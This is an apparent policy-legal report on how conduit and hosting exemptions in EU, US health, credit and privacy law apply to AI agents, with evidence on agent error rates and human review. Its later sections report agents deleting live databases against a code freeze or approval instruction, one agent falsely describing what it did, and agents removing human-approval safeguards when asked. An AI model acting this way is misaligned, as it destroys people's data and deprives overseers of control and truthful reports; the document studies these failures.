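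The law firm De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* explains that either knowledge or control is enough for a provider to lose the exemption. A provider with control therefore loses it even if automation keeps the provider from learning what the information is. An algorithm that only sorts and indexes information to make it easier to find does not give the provider control. Coyote's software did more, since it combined drivers' reports, filtered out unconfirmed ones and generated traffic information from the rest. The Court left the French court to decide whether this amounted to control.

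A month later the Court applied similar reasoning to Google, which Italy's communications regulator had fined €750,000 over YouTube videos promoting gambling. Google had reviewed the channel's theme and some of its videos before agreeing to share advertising revenue with its creator. The CJEU's *Multimedia platforms* (2026) describes an exempt provider's activity as "strictly technical, automated and passive". According to a footnote, automated processing does not preserve the exemption if the operator has already set the conditions of broadcast through an algorithm.

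Both judgments interpret the DSA's predecessor, the e-Commerce Directive. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* doubts that the DSA would change the outcome, because its recital 18 has the same language about an active role.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thinks the Court has gone too far. EFF's *New EU Court of Justice Ruling on Platform Liability* (2026) argues that platforms should not lose the exemption for using algorithms to decide how and in what order people see content, since virtually every major platform does this. Recital 22 of the DSA gives the objection some support, because it says that recommending content based on users' profiles is not enough to give a host specific knowledge of illegal material. But that recital is about knowledge, and the Court now treats control as a separate ground for losing the exemption.

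The objection is much weaker for agents. A social network ranks posts that users have already chosen to publish, whereas an agent may decide whether anyone sends a message at all. Makers of agents have one argument left, because as De Bandt describes the ruling, the algorithm must determine the dissemination in the interest of the operator or its service. The clinic agent's maker could reply that the agent chooses specialists in the clinic's interest. That would be fairly convincing if the agent applied the clinic's own criteria, but not if it favored specialists who paid the maker for referrals.

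### HIPAA's conduit exception

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, applies to most health care providers, to health insurers and to their "business associates", which are companies that create, receive, maintain or transmit patient information on their behalf. A business associate must sign a contract that limits what it does with the information, keep the information secure and report breaches. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) exempts conduits such as the postal service.

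HHS interprets the conduit exception narrowly. Its guidance page *Can a CSP be considered to be a "conduit"* limits the exception to services that only transmit information, with no storage except what the transmission temporarily requires. A conduit's access to the information must be "only transient in nature". A company that both transmits and stores records for a hospital is a business associate for the transmission as well as the storage. Under device law, by contrast, a function that only transfers data can stay exempt even when another part of the same product is regulated.

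The conduit exception doesn't cover cloud companies that store encrypted records without the key, so they have privacy duties even though they can't read the records. HHS explains that encryption protects only confidentiality and doesn't stop malware from corrupting a record or ensure that doctors can reach it after a system failure. The company also controls the storage system's administrative tools, which an intruder could use. HHS does adjust the duties, so a hospital that controls who can view the records may handle some of the access controls itself.

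This reasoning applies more strongly to an agent, which has to read a record to do anything useful with it. Most agents also store logs or a memory of earlier work. A maker could delete everything after each task, but the practice would then have trouble reconstructing a mistake. The maker would still have little claim to be a conduit, because an agent that picks documents and recipients does more than transmit information. A company that runs the clinic agent as an online service is therefore a business associate. A company that only sells the software, which the practice runs on its own computers, is generally not one if it has no access to patient information.

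HIPAA applies in the same way whether or not a person approves what the agent does. It lets a practice send records to another provider for treatment without the patient's authorization, and it does not require a person to decide on each disclosure. HIPAA therefore regulates the agent's maker much more reliably than device law does, but it regulates how the maker protects the data. It mostly leaves the practice to judge whether there was a good reason to send the record.

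### Conduits in credit reporting

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that regularly assemble or evaluate information about consumers to supply reports to lenders, landlords, employers and others. These companies, called consumer reporting agencies, must follow reasonable procedures to keep their reports accurate and must investigate entries that consumers dispute. In a 2011 report, Federal Trade Commission staff interpreted the Act's definition of these agencies to exclude companies that perform only mechanical tasks in transmitting the information. For example, a courier who delivers a sealed credit file does not assemble or evaluate the information in it.

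An agent can cross this line without anyone noticing. Suppose a man applying for an apartment asks an agent to show the landlord that he can afford it. If the agent forwards his bank statement unchanged, it does something close to what the courier does. But if it gathers transactions from three accounts through open-banking access, leaves out transfers between them and reports an average income of $4,300 a month, it has assembled and evaluated the information.

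The agent's maker could argue that it is not a consumer reporting agency because it works for the applicant and is not in the business of supplying reports to landlords. It could also cite a 2019 decision in which a federal appeals court in California held that Fannie Mae, the mortgage company, was not a consumer reporting agency, although lenders use its software to evaluate borrowers. The court reasoned that the person who uses a tool performs the act, not the tool's maker. This reasoning fits a program that a loan officer operates, but it fits an agent less well because the agent decides which accounts to include and how to treat an irregular payment, and usually runs on its maker's servers.

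Federal regulators have not settled what counts as "assembling or evaluating." The CFPB proposed a definition in December 2024 but withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

### Agents' access to health records

US law also limits how far holders of health records can restrict AI agents' access to them. The 21st Century Cures Act prohibits health care providers, developers of certified health IT and health information networks from "information blocking", which means practices likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. Exceptions apply, including for privacy and security.

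In December 2025 the federal health IT office, then called ASTP/ONC, confirmed that the information blocking rules also protect automated access. Its *FAQ Topics* (2025) states that interfering with automation technologies, including "agentic artificial intelligence", could fall under the rules, because the definition of information blocking doesn't depend on the means of access. A vendor of health record software therefore takes a legal risk if it blocks an agent merely for being an agent, though it may have a valid security reason to block one.

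The office wanted to write this into the regulations through a proposed rule, HTI-5. Its definitions of "access" and "use" would have covered automated means, "including, without limitation, autonomous AI systems", according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. Another proposed change matters more for write access. The current rules let a record holder refuse some requests from third parties that want to modify health information, and ASTP/ONC's summary of the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists the removal of that ground for refusal.

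Neither change has happened. Vaidya (2026) reported in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final rule of October 2026 eased certification requirements but postponed decisions on information blocking. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of record software, welcomed the delay and said the office had taken its concerns seriously.

US rules currently treat an agent that reads records much like a person who reads them, but an outside company that wants its agent to edit records can be refused. A business associate cannot refuse in this way when the health care provider it works for asks for the ability to modify records, so a clinic can press its record vendor to let the clinic's agent write to the chart.

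ONC still intends to widen write access. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), it plans to focus future certification on connections that "move beyond read-only interactions". It also mentions the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside data and tools. These plans are hard to reconcile with FDA's view that the patient-record exclusion covers only work by health care professionals or people they supervise. The two agencies should at least agree on whether a record must show which entries an agent wrote and whether anyone checked them.

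Patients can also use their own agents to collect their health records. HHS finalized changes to the HIPAA Privacy Rule in November 2026 that cut the time for answering a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, with one possible extension. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that the changes also define a "personal health application" as an app that the consumer directs and that no HIPAA-regulated organization manages. Such an agent could fit this definition. Its maker would then receive the data without being a business associate, so HIPAA would not protect the patient's copy. Providers and insurers must comply 240 days after publication, around mid-July 2027.

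### Controllers and processors under the GDPR

The GDPR has no conduit exemption of this kind. It divides responsibility between controllers, who decide why and how personal data is processed, and processors, who process it for a controller and follow its documented instructions. Controllers have most of the duties, such as having a legal basis for the processing and answering people who ask about their data. If the clinic agent worked for a practice in Europe, the practice would normally be the controller and the company running the agent its processor.

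A processor can make some decisions without becoming a controller. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, distinguishes essential from non-essential means of processing. Only the controller may decide the essential means: which data to process, about whom, for how long and who may receive them. A processor may decide non-essential means, such as which software to use and the details of security.

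The clinic agent is hard to classify under this scheme because it chooses both the data and the recipient in step 6. Software can't be a controller, so who the controller is depends on which organization made the choice. If the practice instructs the agent to send recent results to specialists who are treating the patient, the practice has determined the kinds of data and recipients, and the agent only applies that instruction. If the instruction is "handle referrals" and the maker's built-in rules determine who receives what, the maker is much closer to being a controller. A vague instruction can shift responsibility to the maker, although the practice remains responsible for having given it.

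Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaches the regulation by determining the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing. This clearly applies if the maker uses patients' records to improve its own model without the practice's permission, because the maker has set a purpose of its own. It applies less clearly when the agent makes a mistake. If hidden text in a referral letter causes the agent to send a record to a stranger, nobody at the maker has chosen a new purpose. That looks more like a security failure, for which the maker can be liable as a processor.

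The CJEU has recently given "controller" a wide meaning. In a Romanian case, an unknown user of an online marketplace posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and phone number. The CJEU (2025) held that the marketplace's operator, Russmedia, was a controller of the personal data in the user's advertisement. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU’s Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* attributes the result to a broad, functional concept of a controller and a strict separation between data protection and intermediary liability rules.

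Because of that separation, the hosting exemption is no defense to a breach of the GDPR, as WSGR Data Advisor's *CJEU Rules on Online Marketplaces Liability for User Content Under the GDPR* (2025) explains. An agent's maker could qualify as a neutral intermediary and still be liable for how it handled personal data. The judgment doesn't make every agent's maker a controller, however. Russmedia published advertisements partly for its own commercial purposes, while a maker that follows a clinic's instructions and does nothing else with the data has a good claim to be a processor.

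The GDPR also restricts automated decisions. Article 22 generally gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. In December 2023 the CJEU held that a German credit agency's score could itself be such a decision when lenders relied heavily on it, rejecting the agency's argument that it only prepared the lenders' decisions. The maker of an agent could therefore face Article 22 if users nearly always follow the agent's output, even if the maker relies on the AI Act's Article 6(3) filter because the agent does only preparatory work.

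### What data protection authorities have said about agents

Data protection authorities have so far applied these existing concepts to agents rather than creating a new category. Nannini and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, describes agentic AI as pursuing goals rather than isolated tasks, with limited human interaction. Such agents fit poorly with a law that requires the controller to specify each purpose in advance, because they work out many of their tasks along the way.

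In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office stressed that organizations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. The risks it identified include purposes so broad that they allow open-ended tasks, access to more personal data than a task needs, and uncertainty about who is controller and who is processor when several companies supply parts of an agent.

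Identifying the controllers can be difficult in practice, even for a small clinic. One company may supply the language model, another the agent, a third the record system and a fourth the messaging service. Each may have a contract describing it as a processor, but under the GDPR a company's role depends on what it decides, not on what the contract calls it. Nannini and colleagues find that agents in nearly every common business use trigger the GDPR, and that Article 22 becomes relevant in some uses, such as screening job applicants. The inventory they recommend of an agent's actions and data flows would also help identify possible controllers, because it would show who can choose the data and recipients at each step.

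### State rules on automated decisions

The California privacy agency's regulations on automated decisions cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. They exclude a list of ordinary tools, including web hosting, data storage, calculators, databases and spreadsheets, "provided that they do not replace human decisionmaking". When a business uses covered technology for a significant decision about housing, employment, education, lending or health care, it must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and in many cases let them opt out. These duties apply from January 1, 2027.

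The proviso makes the exemption depend on how a business uses a tool, not on what kind of tool it is. Suppose a large property company keeps rental applications in a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet is exempt while a manager reads it and chooses a tenant. If the company adds a formula that rejects everyone below a certain income, and sends the rejections without anyone reviewing them, the spreadsheet replaces the manager's decision and loses the exemption. An agent that reads the spreadsheet and emails the rejections also replaces the manager's decision, even if its maker calls it a database assistant.

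California also defines human involvement more carefully than most laws that assume it. The reviewer must know how to interpret the technology's output, analyze that output and other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A clerk who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes would not meet this definition. But the technology falls outside these rules if a qualified manager really does review each case, even if the manager almost always follows its recommendation.

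Colorado took a wider approach. Its AI Act of 2024 also excluded databases, data storage, calculators and spreadsheets, unless they made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. In May 2026, before the Act's main duties applied, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences a consequential decision. Adding a human reviewer can take software outside the law in California, but it doesn't automatically do so in Colorado, because software can materially influence a decision even when a person makes the final choice.

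Colorado's test is better for an agent that prepares a case so thoroughly that the reviewer has little left to do. California's is easier to apply, because a company can check whether its reviewers have the necessary knowledge, time and authority. Colorado's test requires measuring how much a recommendation influenced the reviewer, which is harder, and a company may not know until it compares decisions made with and without the software.

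### Steps 4 and 6 of the clinic agent

In step 4 the agent files a claim with the patient's insurer. It is not a conduit, since it chooses the billing codes and writes the claim. In the United States, a company that runs the agent for the practice is a business associate, and it could have the heavier status of a health care clearinghouse, which HIPAA regulates directly. Clearinghouses include billing services that convert another organization's health information from a nonstandard format into a standard one. If the maker's service turns the physician's notes into standard electronic claims, it may be a clearinghouse. Converting formats is also one of the functions permitted by the data-transfer exclusion, so an activity that helps software avoid regulation as a device can bring its maker directly under health privacy law.

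HIPAA also requires the practice to make reasonable efforts to limit the claim to the minimum information necessary for payment. An agent that attaches the whole chart to avoid a query from the insurer would probably breach this rule, even if every code is correct.

The ban on information blocking may not help the clinic's computer-use agent log in to an insurer's website. The ban doesn't cover insurers as such, so an insurer could refuse to let the agent log in, unless the insurer also falls into one of the covered groups or another law requires access.

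In step 6, the legal position depends mostly on who makes the choices. The table covers the case where the maker runs the agent as an online service for the practice. Its classifications are inferences from the rules, and no court or authority has ruled on these arrangements.

| Arrangement | The three conduit conditions in the EU | Maker's likely role under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| The physician picks the file and the specialist, and the agent sends it | Arguably met | Processor |
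| The physician names the specialist, and the agent picks the documents | Not met, because the agent selects the information | Processor, if the practice has set limits on what to send |
| The agent decides to send a record and picks the documents and the specialist | None met | Processor if the practice's instructions settle the kinds of data and recipients; otherwise possibly a controller |
| The maker also uses the record to improve its own products | No effect on the conditions | Controller for that use |

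Under HIPAA, the maker is a business associate in every row of the table. HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply when one provider sends records to another for treatment, so an agent that sends a skin specialist 20 years of psychiatric notes might not violate the rule. The GDPR also limits data to what is necessary, but it has no such exception for treatment. A US practice that wants the same protection has to build it into the agent's permissions, for example by letting the agent attach only recent results without approval.

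If the agent sends the record to the wrong Dr. Martin, HIPAA presumes a breach unless the practice can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The maker must tell the practice, and the practice must notify the patient within 60 days of discovering the breach. But the agent's log records the message as a successful delivery, so the practice may not learn of the error until the right specialist asks where the record is.

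## Evidence on agents' errors and on human review

Lawmakers exempted passive software because they believed that it does little harm and that a person will catch its mistakes. The evidence for the first belief is thin because nobody has to report harm from exempt software, and most of the evidence concerns software that can't act. The second belief has less support, because clinicians in experiments often accept wrong suggestions from software, even after training or when the software shows its reasons.

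### FDA's reports on exempt software

When Congress removed five kinds of software function from device law in 2016, it also required a report every two years on their risks and benefits to health. FDA published the fourth, *Report on Risks and Benefits to Health of Non-Device Software Functions*, in 2024. The agency searched the research literature from July 2022 to July 2024, interviewed outside experts, invited public comments and looked through two databases of adverse event reports. It found more benefits than risks, as it had in the 2022 report.

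Some of the benefits are substantial. In one study, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions fell more in cardiac intensive care units that used software to collect and display data from bedside monitors than in units without it. The Veterans Health Administration cut the time to schedule a recurring appointment from five minutes to one.

The worst harm in the 2024 report occurred when a system displayed the wrong patient's name in a health record, leading clinicians to misdiagnose the patient and perform an improper surgery. The most common reports concerned phone apps that show glucose monitor readings. More than 24 described trouble connecting the app to the monitor. In 15 of these events the patient's blood sugar fell too low, and three of those patients needed hospital care. The apps had only failed to show a reading, the kind of function the data-transfer exclusion covers.

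FDA includes products that mix exempt and regulated functions. This may explain why it has so many reports about glucose apps, since companies that make regulated glucose monitors must report injuries.

Three cases in the 2022 report are close to the clinic agent's work:

- An electronic prescribing system didn't sort patients by provider, and someone selected a patient in another state for a medication refill. The pharmacy caught the error after speaking to the patient.
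- Medication software couldn't tell the drugs a patient already took at home from those newly prescribed in the emergency department. The manufacturer didn't fix it, so the hospital had to get medication histories elsewhere.
- After a hospital moved its medication records to a new system, the screen cut off drug names. Staff mistook one drug for another, and some patients' lists contained duplicates.

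In each case a person eventually noticed the error. An agent that updates the medication list and then sends a renewal would base the renewal on the faulty list, and people might have no reason to check.

FDA acknowledges that its reports may underrepresent harm because makers of exempt software have no duty to report it. The agency leaves out reports with incomplete information about the malfunction, doesn't verify the rest, and warns that nobody can use them to estimate how often such events happen. It also includes studies regardless of their quality. The finding of "more benefits than risks" therefore compares published studies, many of which set out to test an improvement, with a small number of mostly voluntary complaints. It is weak evidence that the software is safe, though it would be surprising if a very common and serious harm had left no trace.

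The reports also predate most agents. Experts FDA interviewed in 2024 thought AI was promising for first drafts of administrative documents but not ready for independent analysis.

The next edition is due in December 2026. On its page *Reports on Non-Device Software Functions*, updated in July, FDA asked for comments by August 13, but no new report appears to have come out by early December. The American Hospital Association represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organizations. In *AHA Responds to FDA Request for Input* (2026), it asks FDA to make permanent its leniency toward software that gives a single recommendation, and to reconsider letting unregulated wellness apps suggest that users see a clinician. It also wants standards for measuring AI-enabled devices after deployment, but these would not by themselves apply to exempt software.

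The hospitals' letter contains no figures on harm and doesn't discuss agents. It describes a software recommendation as one of many inputs to a clinician's judgment, which is the claim that most needs testing. The omission is unfortunate because hospitals are probably better placed than anyone to supply the missing data.

### How well agents change records

Researchers have measured agents' errors more carefully than FDA can measure harm, but they have done so in simulated record systems. The best-known test, MedAgentBench, has 300 tasks. Some only require reading the record, such as finding a patient's latest magnesium level, while others require writing to it, such as placing an order. Each agent gets one attempt per task. *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a suite of medical benchmarks, reports that the original success rates ranged from 4.0% to 69.67%. In the original paper, *MedAgentBench*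 (2025), Jiang and colleagues found that the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the reading tasks but only 54% of the writing tasks.

A second version had 300 new tasks. GPT-4.1 completed 91.0% of them, and 98.0% after the researchers gave it a memory built from tasks it had failed earlier. That gain is real but somewhat overstated, because the memory came from practice on similar work.

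*MedUIGym* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores. It combines 17 existing benchmarks in one simulated hospital record system, where agents work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. The researchers tested the most expensive models on about a tenth of the tasks because they cost so much to run. The table shows the results of the best model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on three sets of tasks that include changes to patient records.

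| Set of tasks | Approximate number attempted | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench, first version | 30 | 100% |
| MedAgentBench, second version | 30 | 86.7% |
| PhysicianBench | 10 | 10% |

These results don't separate reading from writing, but a perfect score on the first set means the old gap between them has closed on simple tasks. A perfect score on 30 tasks is still compatible with a fairly high error rate, since an agent that fails one task in ten would get all 30 right about 4% of the time. The twelve models did not include the strongest ones on sale in late 2026, so the best current agents may do better.

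PhysicianBench is much harder because the agent must get every part of a long task right. In one case, the patient has a drug-resistant urinary infection and is about to start chemotherapy. The agent has to check kidney function, choose an antibiotic and document that it is safe. This is closer to the clinic agent's work than looking up a magnesium level, because an early mistake carries through to the prescription.

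Qiao and colleagues also ran a cheaper model, GLM-5.3-Flash, 16 times on each of 261 tasks. Averaged across the benchmarks, it solved 78.8% of tasks at least once but only 11.3% in all 16 runs. A clinic that sees an agent succeed on a few trial cases may therefore learn little about how it will do on the same work later.

The researchers examined this model's mistakes on a larger set of 601 tasks and found errors in using the interface on 156 of them. On 98 of those, the agent had acted on the wrong button, field or record. In another case, it entered a daily maximum of 50 mg for a treatment that allowed at most 45 mg, which would look normal to anyone who didn't know the correct limit.

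*HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on insurance paperwork. Its 135 tasks, built with practicing administrators, cover prior authorizations, denied claims and orders for medical equipment. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, fully completed 36.3% of them. It passed 96.5% of the checks on finding information but only 70.7% of those on final actions such as submitting a form or sending a fax. As of April 2026, then, the best agent was still much less reliable at acting than at finding information, at least on long tasks across several systems.

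Newer models would probably score higher. Bedi and colleagues improved a small open model by 23 percentage points by training it on just 100 of the tasks. The scores still matter for the exemptions, because US device law exempts step 4 of the clinic agent's work, filing the claim, more completely than any other step.

A failed task is not necessarily harmful. Agents in this test often ran out of steps before finishing, which leaves a form unsent and wastes somebody's time. Submitting the wrong form does more damage, but both count as failures. An agent can also pass despite making a harmful change, because a benchmark that checks whether the requested order is in the chart may not detect what else the agent changed.

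### Harm that builds up over several turns

Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Boiling the Frog*, tested whether agents make dangerous changes when the request comes in the middle of ordinary work. They wrote 157 scenarios in which an agent can list, read and write files in a simulated office. In one, the user asks the agent to explain the company's rules for releasing software, then to raise a testing threshold from 80% to 90%. The user next mentions that a vice president wants the release out by Friday, and finally asks the agent to remove or change the requirement for human approval. The researchers count a failure only if the file ends up in an unsafe state, whatever the agent writes in reply.

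Across nine models, 44.4% of the risky requests ended in an unsafe change. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. The models did worst on requests to weaken oversight, such as the one about approval, where six of the nine made the unsafe change every time. If human approval is a setting in a file that the agent can edit, the agent can remove the safeguard that justified exempting the agent from regulation.

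The evidence that gradual build-up causes the failures is weaker. Risky requests that came first succeeded less often than those that came after several harmless ones, but the scenarios also differed in other ways. The researchers ran each scenario once per model, and the models included several small, cheap ones. A user asked for every unsafe change, so the 44.4% figure measures how often agents go along with a bad request, not how often they would disable a safeguard on their own.

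A low rate of unsafe changes can also be misleading. When the researchers ran GPT-5.3 Codex in a different control program, the model's rate fell from 23.1% to 3.8%, but the model also nearly stopped making the legitimate edits users asked for.

Having a second agent check the first may not catch such errors. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026) studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks, and traced much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and they more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Group chats and mutual critique did not reliably help. Adding a reviewer therefore seems to help only if someone makes that reviewer responsible for something specific, and the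 same may well be true of human reviewers.

### Agents that deleted live records

Bisconti and colleagues also list several incidents outside the laboratory. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and companies. The customer, investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. The agent then gave a false account of what it had done. Lemkin later recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

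In a later case, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, reportedly deleted the production database of the company PocketOS along with the backups, which disrupted service to customers. An OpenClaw agent reportedly began deleting the inbox of an AI security researcher at Meta who had told it to wait for approval.

Lemkin and the Meta researcher had both given the right instruction. This didn't protect them because their agents still had permission to delete, and an instruction to a language model is only text that the model may fail to follow. The loss of the backups at PocketOS also shows that whether an action is reversible can depend on what else the agent can reach.

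None of these incidents involved a medical chart, a benefits file or a patient's bank account, and the public accounts come largely from the people affected. The incidents show that such failures happen, but not how often. People are also most likely to hear about failures like these, because an empty database is easy to notice. If an agent removed an allergy from a patient's chart, the clinic might never connect the missing entry with the reaction that followed.

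### Whether people notice wrong outputs

*Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes the closest experiment to a physician approving an agent's work. Twenty primary care physicians answered 18 simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors the researchers had inserted. The physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts unchanged. The sample is small, and the physicians may have been less careful because no real patient could be harmed. But they had the draft and the patient's message in front of them, and their only task was to decide what to send.

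Training doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. One group received sound advice from a language model on six cases, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic scores averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

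Showing the software's reasons may not help much either, though the US exclusion for clinical decision support depends on the clinician being able to review the basis for the advice. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians nine cases of acute respiratory failure. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. It fell 11.3 percentage points below that baseline when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and 9.1 points below it when the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on. The difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. A written guideline with the patient's own values might be easier to check than a highlighted X-ray, so this result may not apply to every kind of explanation.

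Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

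Evidence on officials is more reassuring. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The civil servants took part soon after a national scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits, which may have made them unusually wary. The experiments also did not test whether participants could tell when the algorithm or the expert was wrong, which caseworkers must be able to do if a benefits office relies on them to catch an agent's mistakes.

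The experiments with clinicians focus on the harm from wrong advice, but software that is usually right can still improve decisions overall. In the X-ray experiment, a sound model raised accuracy by 2.9 points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The exemptions, however, rely on people to catch the software's errors, and the clinicians did badly when the software was wrong.

### Frequent requests and rare errors

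Reviewing 80 renewals a day is different from reviewing one. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker and colleagues (2017) followed 112 primary care clinicians who received automated reminders in their record system. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit. Repeated reminders also lowered acceptance. But the researchers found no sign that clinicians grew tired of a new alert simply as time passed, which suggests that volume and repetition matter more than familiarity.

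This study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders differ from those who trigger few. Alerts also differ from an agent's requests for approval, because the lazy response to an alert is to ignore it, while the lazy response to a request is to click yes. In both cases people stop examining each item, and when an agent has write access, its action then goes ahead.

FDA's 2022 report describes a similar problem at Veterans Affairs facilities. Staff told physicians about critical test results in person or by phone, but sent less urgent abnormal results through the record system. Physicians received so many notifications each day that they missed some of these results, and patients waited longer for follow-up. The study was qualitative, so it did not measure how many results were missed.

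There is some direct evidence on how people approve agents' actions, though not from medicine. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary. That may be sensible for code, which people can usually test and restore, but it is less suitable for a prescription or a bank debit, where the harm may happen before anyone can see a problem.

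Physicians who review an agent's prescriptions could miss a larger share of its errors as the agent improves and errors become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing prescriptions is not a visual search, so the same pattern may not hold.

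Patients could still be safer with a better agent, even if the physician stops checking its work. Suppose an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 prescription renewals and the physician misses 30% of them, so 3 reach the pharmacy. If a better agent makes one error in 1,000, at most one reaches the pharmacy, with or without review. But to make this argument, a company would have to know its agent's error rate, and it can't learn that from a physician who has stopped checking.

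### How often deployed agents cause harm

Nobody knows how often deployed agents cause harm in exempt settings. An estimate would require the number of actions agents take, the share that are wrong, the share of those errors that people catch, and the consequences of the rest. FDA's reports don't give the number of actions and include only a few examples of the consequences. Benchmarks measure the error rate, but on simulated patients. Experiments with clinicians provide evidence on how many errors people catch, but as many as half the cases contained errors, far more than a working clinic would tolerate. Utah has not published the share of errors caught in its prescription pilot.

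Judging an agent fairly also requires knowing how often the people who do this work now make errors. Clerks choose wrong billing codes, and physicians renew drugs they should have stopped. An agent that makes mistakes in 2% of claims might be an improvement at one clinic and much worse than the current staff at another.

A practice could estimate the agent's error rate by having someone carefully recheck a random sample of its renewals. If 300 renewals contain no errors, the true rate is probably below 1%. But the most important errors, those that seriously injure patients, are much rarer. To show with the same confidence that they occur in fewer than one renewal in 100,000, reviewers would have to follow about 300,000 renewals without finding a serious injury. No ordinary practice sends that many, so the evidence would have to come from many clinics reporting to the same place. US device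 law doesn't require such reporting from clinics or the makers of exempt software.

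## Where oversight could begin

Lawmakers have to decide where oversight should start, even though they don't know how often agents cause harm. The literature on agents contains seven main proposals, which differ mostly in what a regulator would examine first, such as the maker's description of the product, the agent's permissions or any resulting injury.

### Stated purpose

One option is to change very little, so that the law would keep classifying software by its maker's stated purpose, and the professional or company using an agent would be accountable for what it does. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* takes this approach to classification and does not treat agents as a separate category of AI. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives similar advice from industry, telling developers that their duties depend on the agent's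 intended use. In its example, an agent issues a refund in seconds, and the company may later have to explain which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it.

The best argument for this approach is that the same technology can be trivial in one use and dangerous in another. Nannini and colleagues compare an agent that screens résumés with one that summarizes meeting notes. Both may run on the same model with similar tools, but only the first can keep somebody from being hired. A test based on purpose separates them, and the maker can apply it before spending money on development.

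Hacker and Holweg (2026) also argue, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, that a general-purpose agent should not count as high-risk merely because someone could use it for a high-risk task. They point to Article 25 of the AI Act, which passes the provider's duties to a customer who puts a general system to such a use. This article would be pointless if every general system were already high-risk. The argument is sound, but it doesn't refute the Commission's draft guidelines, because they still let a provider exclude high-risk uses if it does so consistently.

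*Mind The Gap* (2026) presents the main objection, which is that an agent's maker can state the goal but can't list in advance the actions the agent will take to reach it. The paper describes a customer who takes a freely available model, adds a program that lets it act in a loop, and gives it write access to a customer database. The customer has transformed the product, though nobody has changed the model's description. Purpose can be hard to classify even without agents. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an expert study of 106 uses of AI in which nearly 40% had no clear place in the AI Act's risk categories.

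Defenders can reply that the customer made the change and should answer for it. This is reasonable for a hospital with its own IT department, but much less so for a practice with two physicians. Gardhouse and colleagues also find that the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems for human oversight, but doesn't clearly require customers to carry out the measures that providers specify. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal scholar's warning that the human overseer may become a "liability sponge", who takes the blame for failures that nobody in that position could realistically prevent. A physician who approves 80 renewals a day could easily end up in this role.

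### Write access

A simple alternative is to end an exemption once the software can change, send or delete records in another system. The closest published proposals add other conditions, but this rule has advantages on its own. A clinic or an inspector can check an agent's permissions on a settings page, and marketing text can't change them. The rule would also give companies a reason to limit agents' access. Nannini and colleagues already want such limits, so that an agent that summarizes email, for example, has a connection that can only read the inbox.

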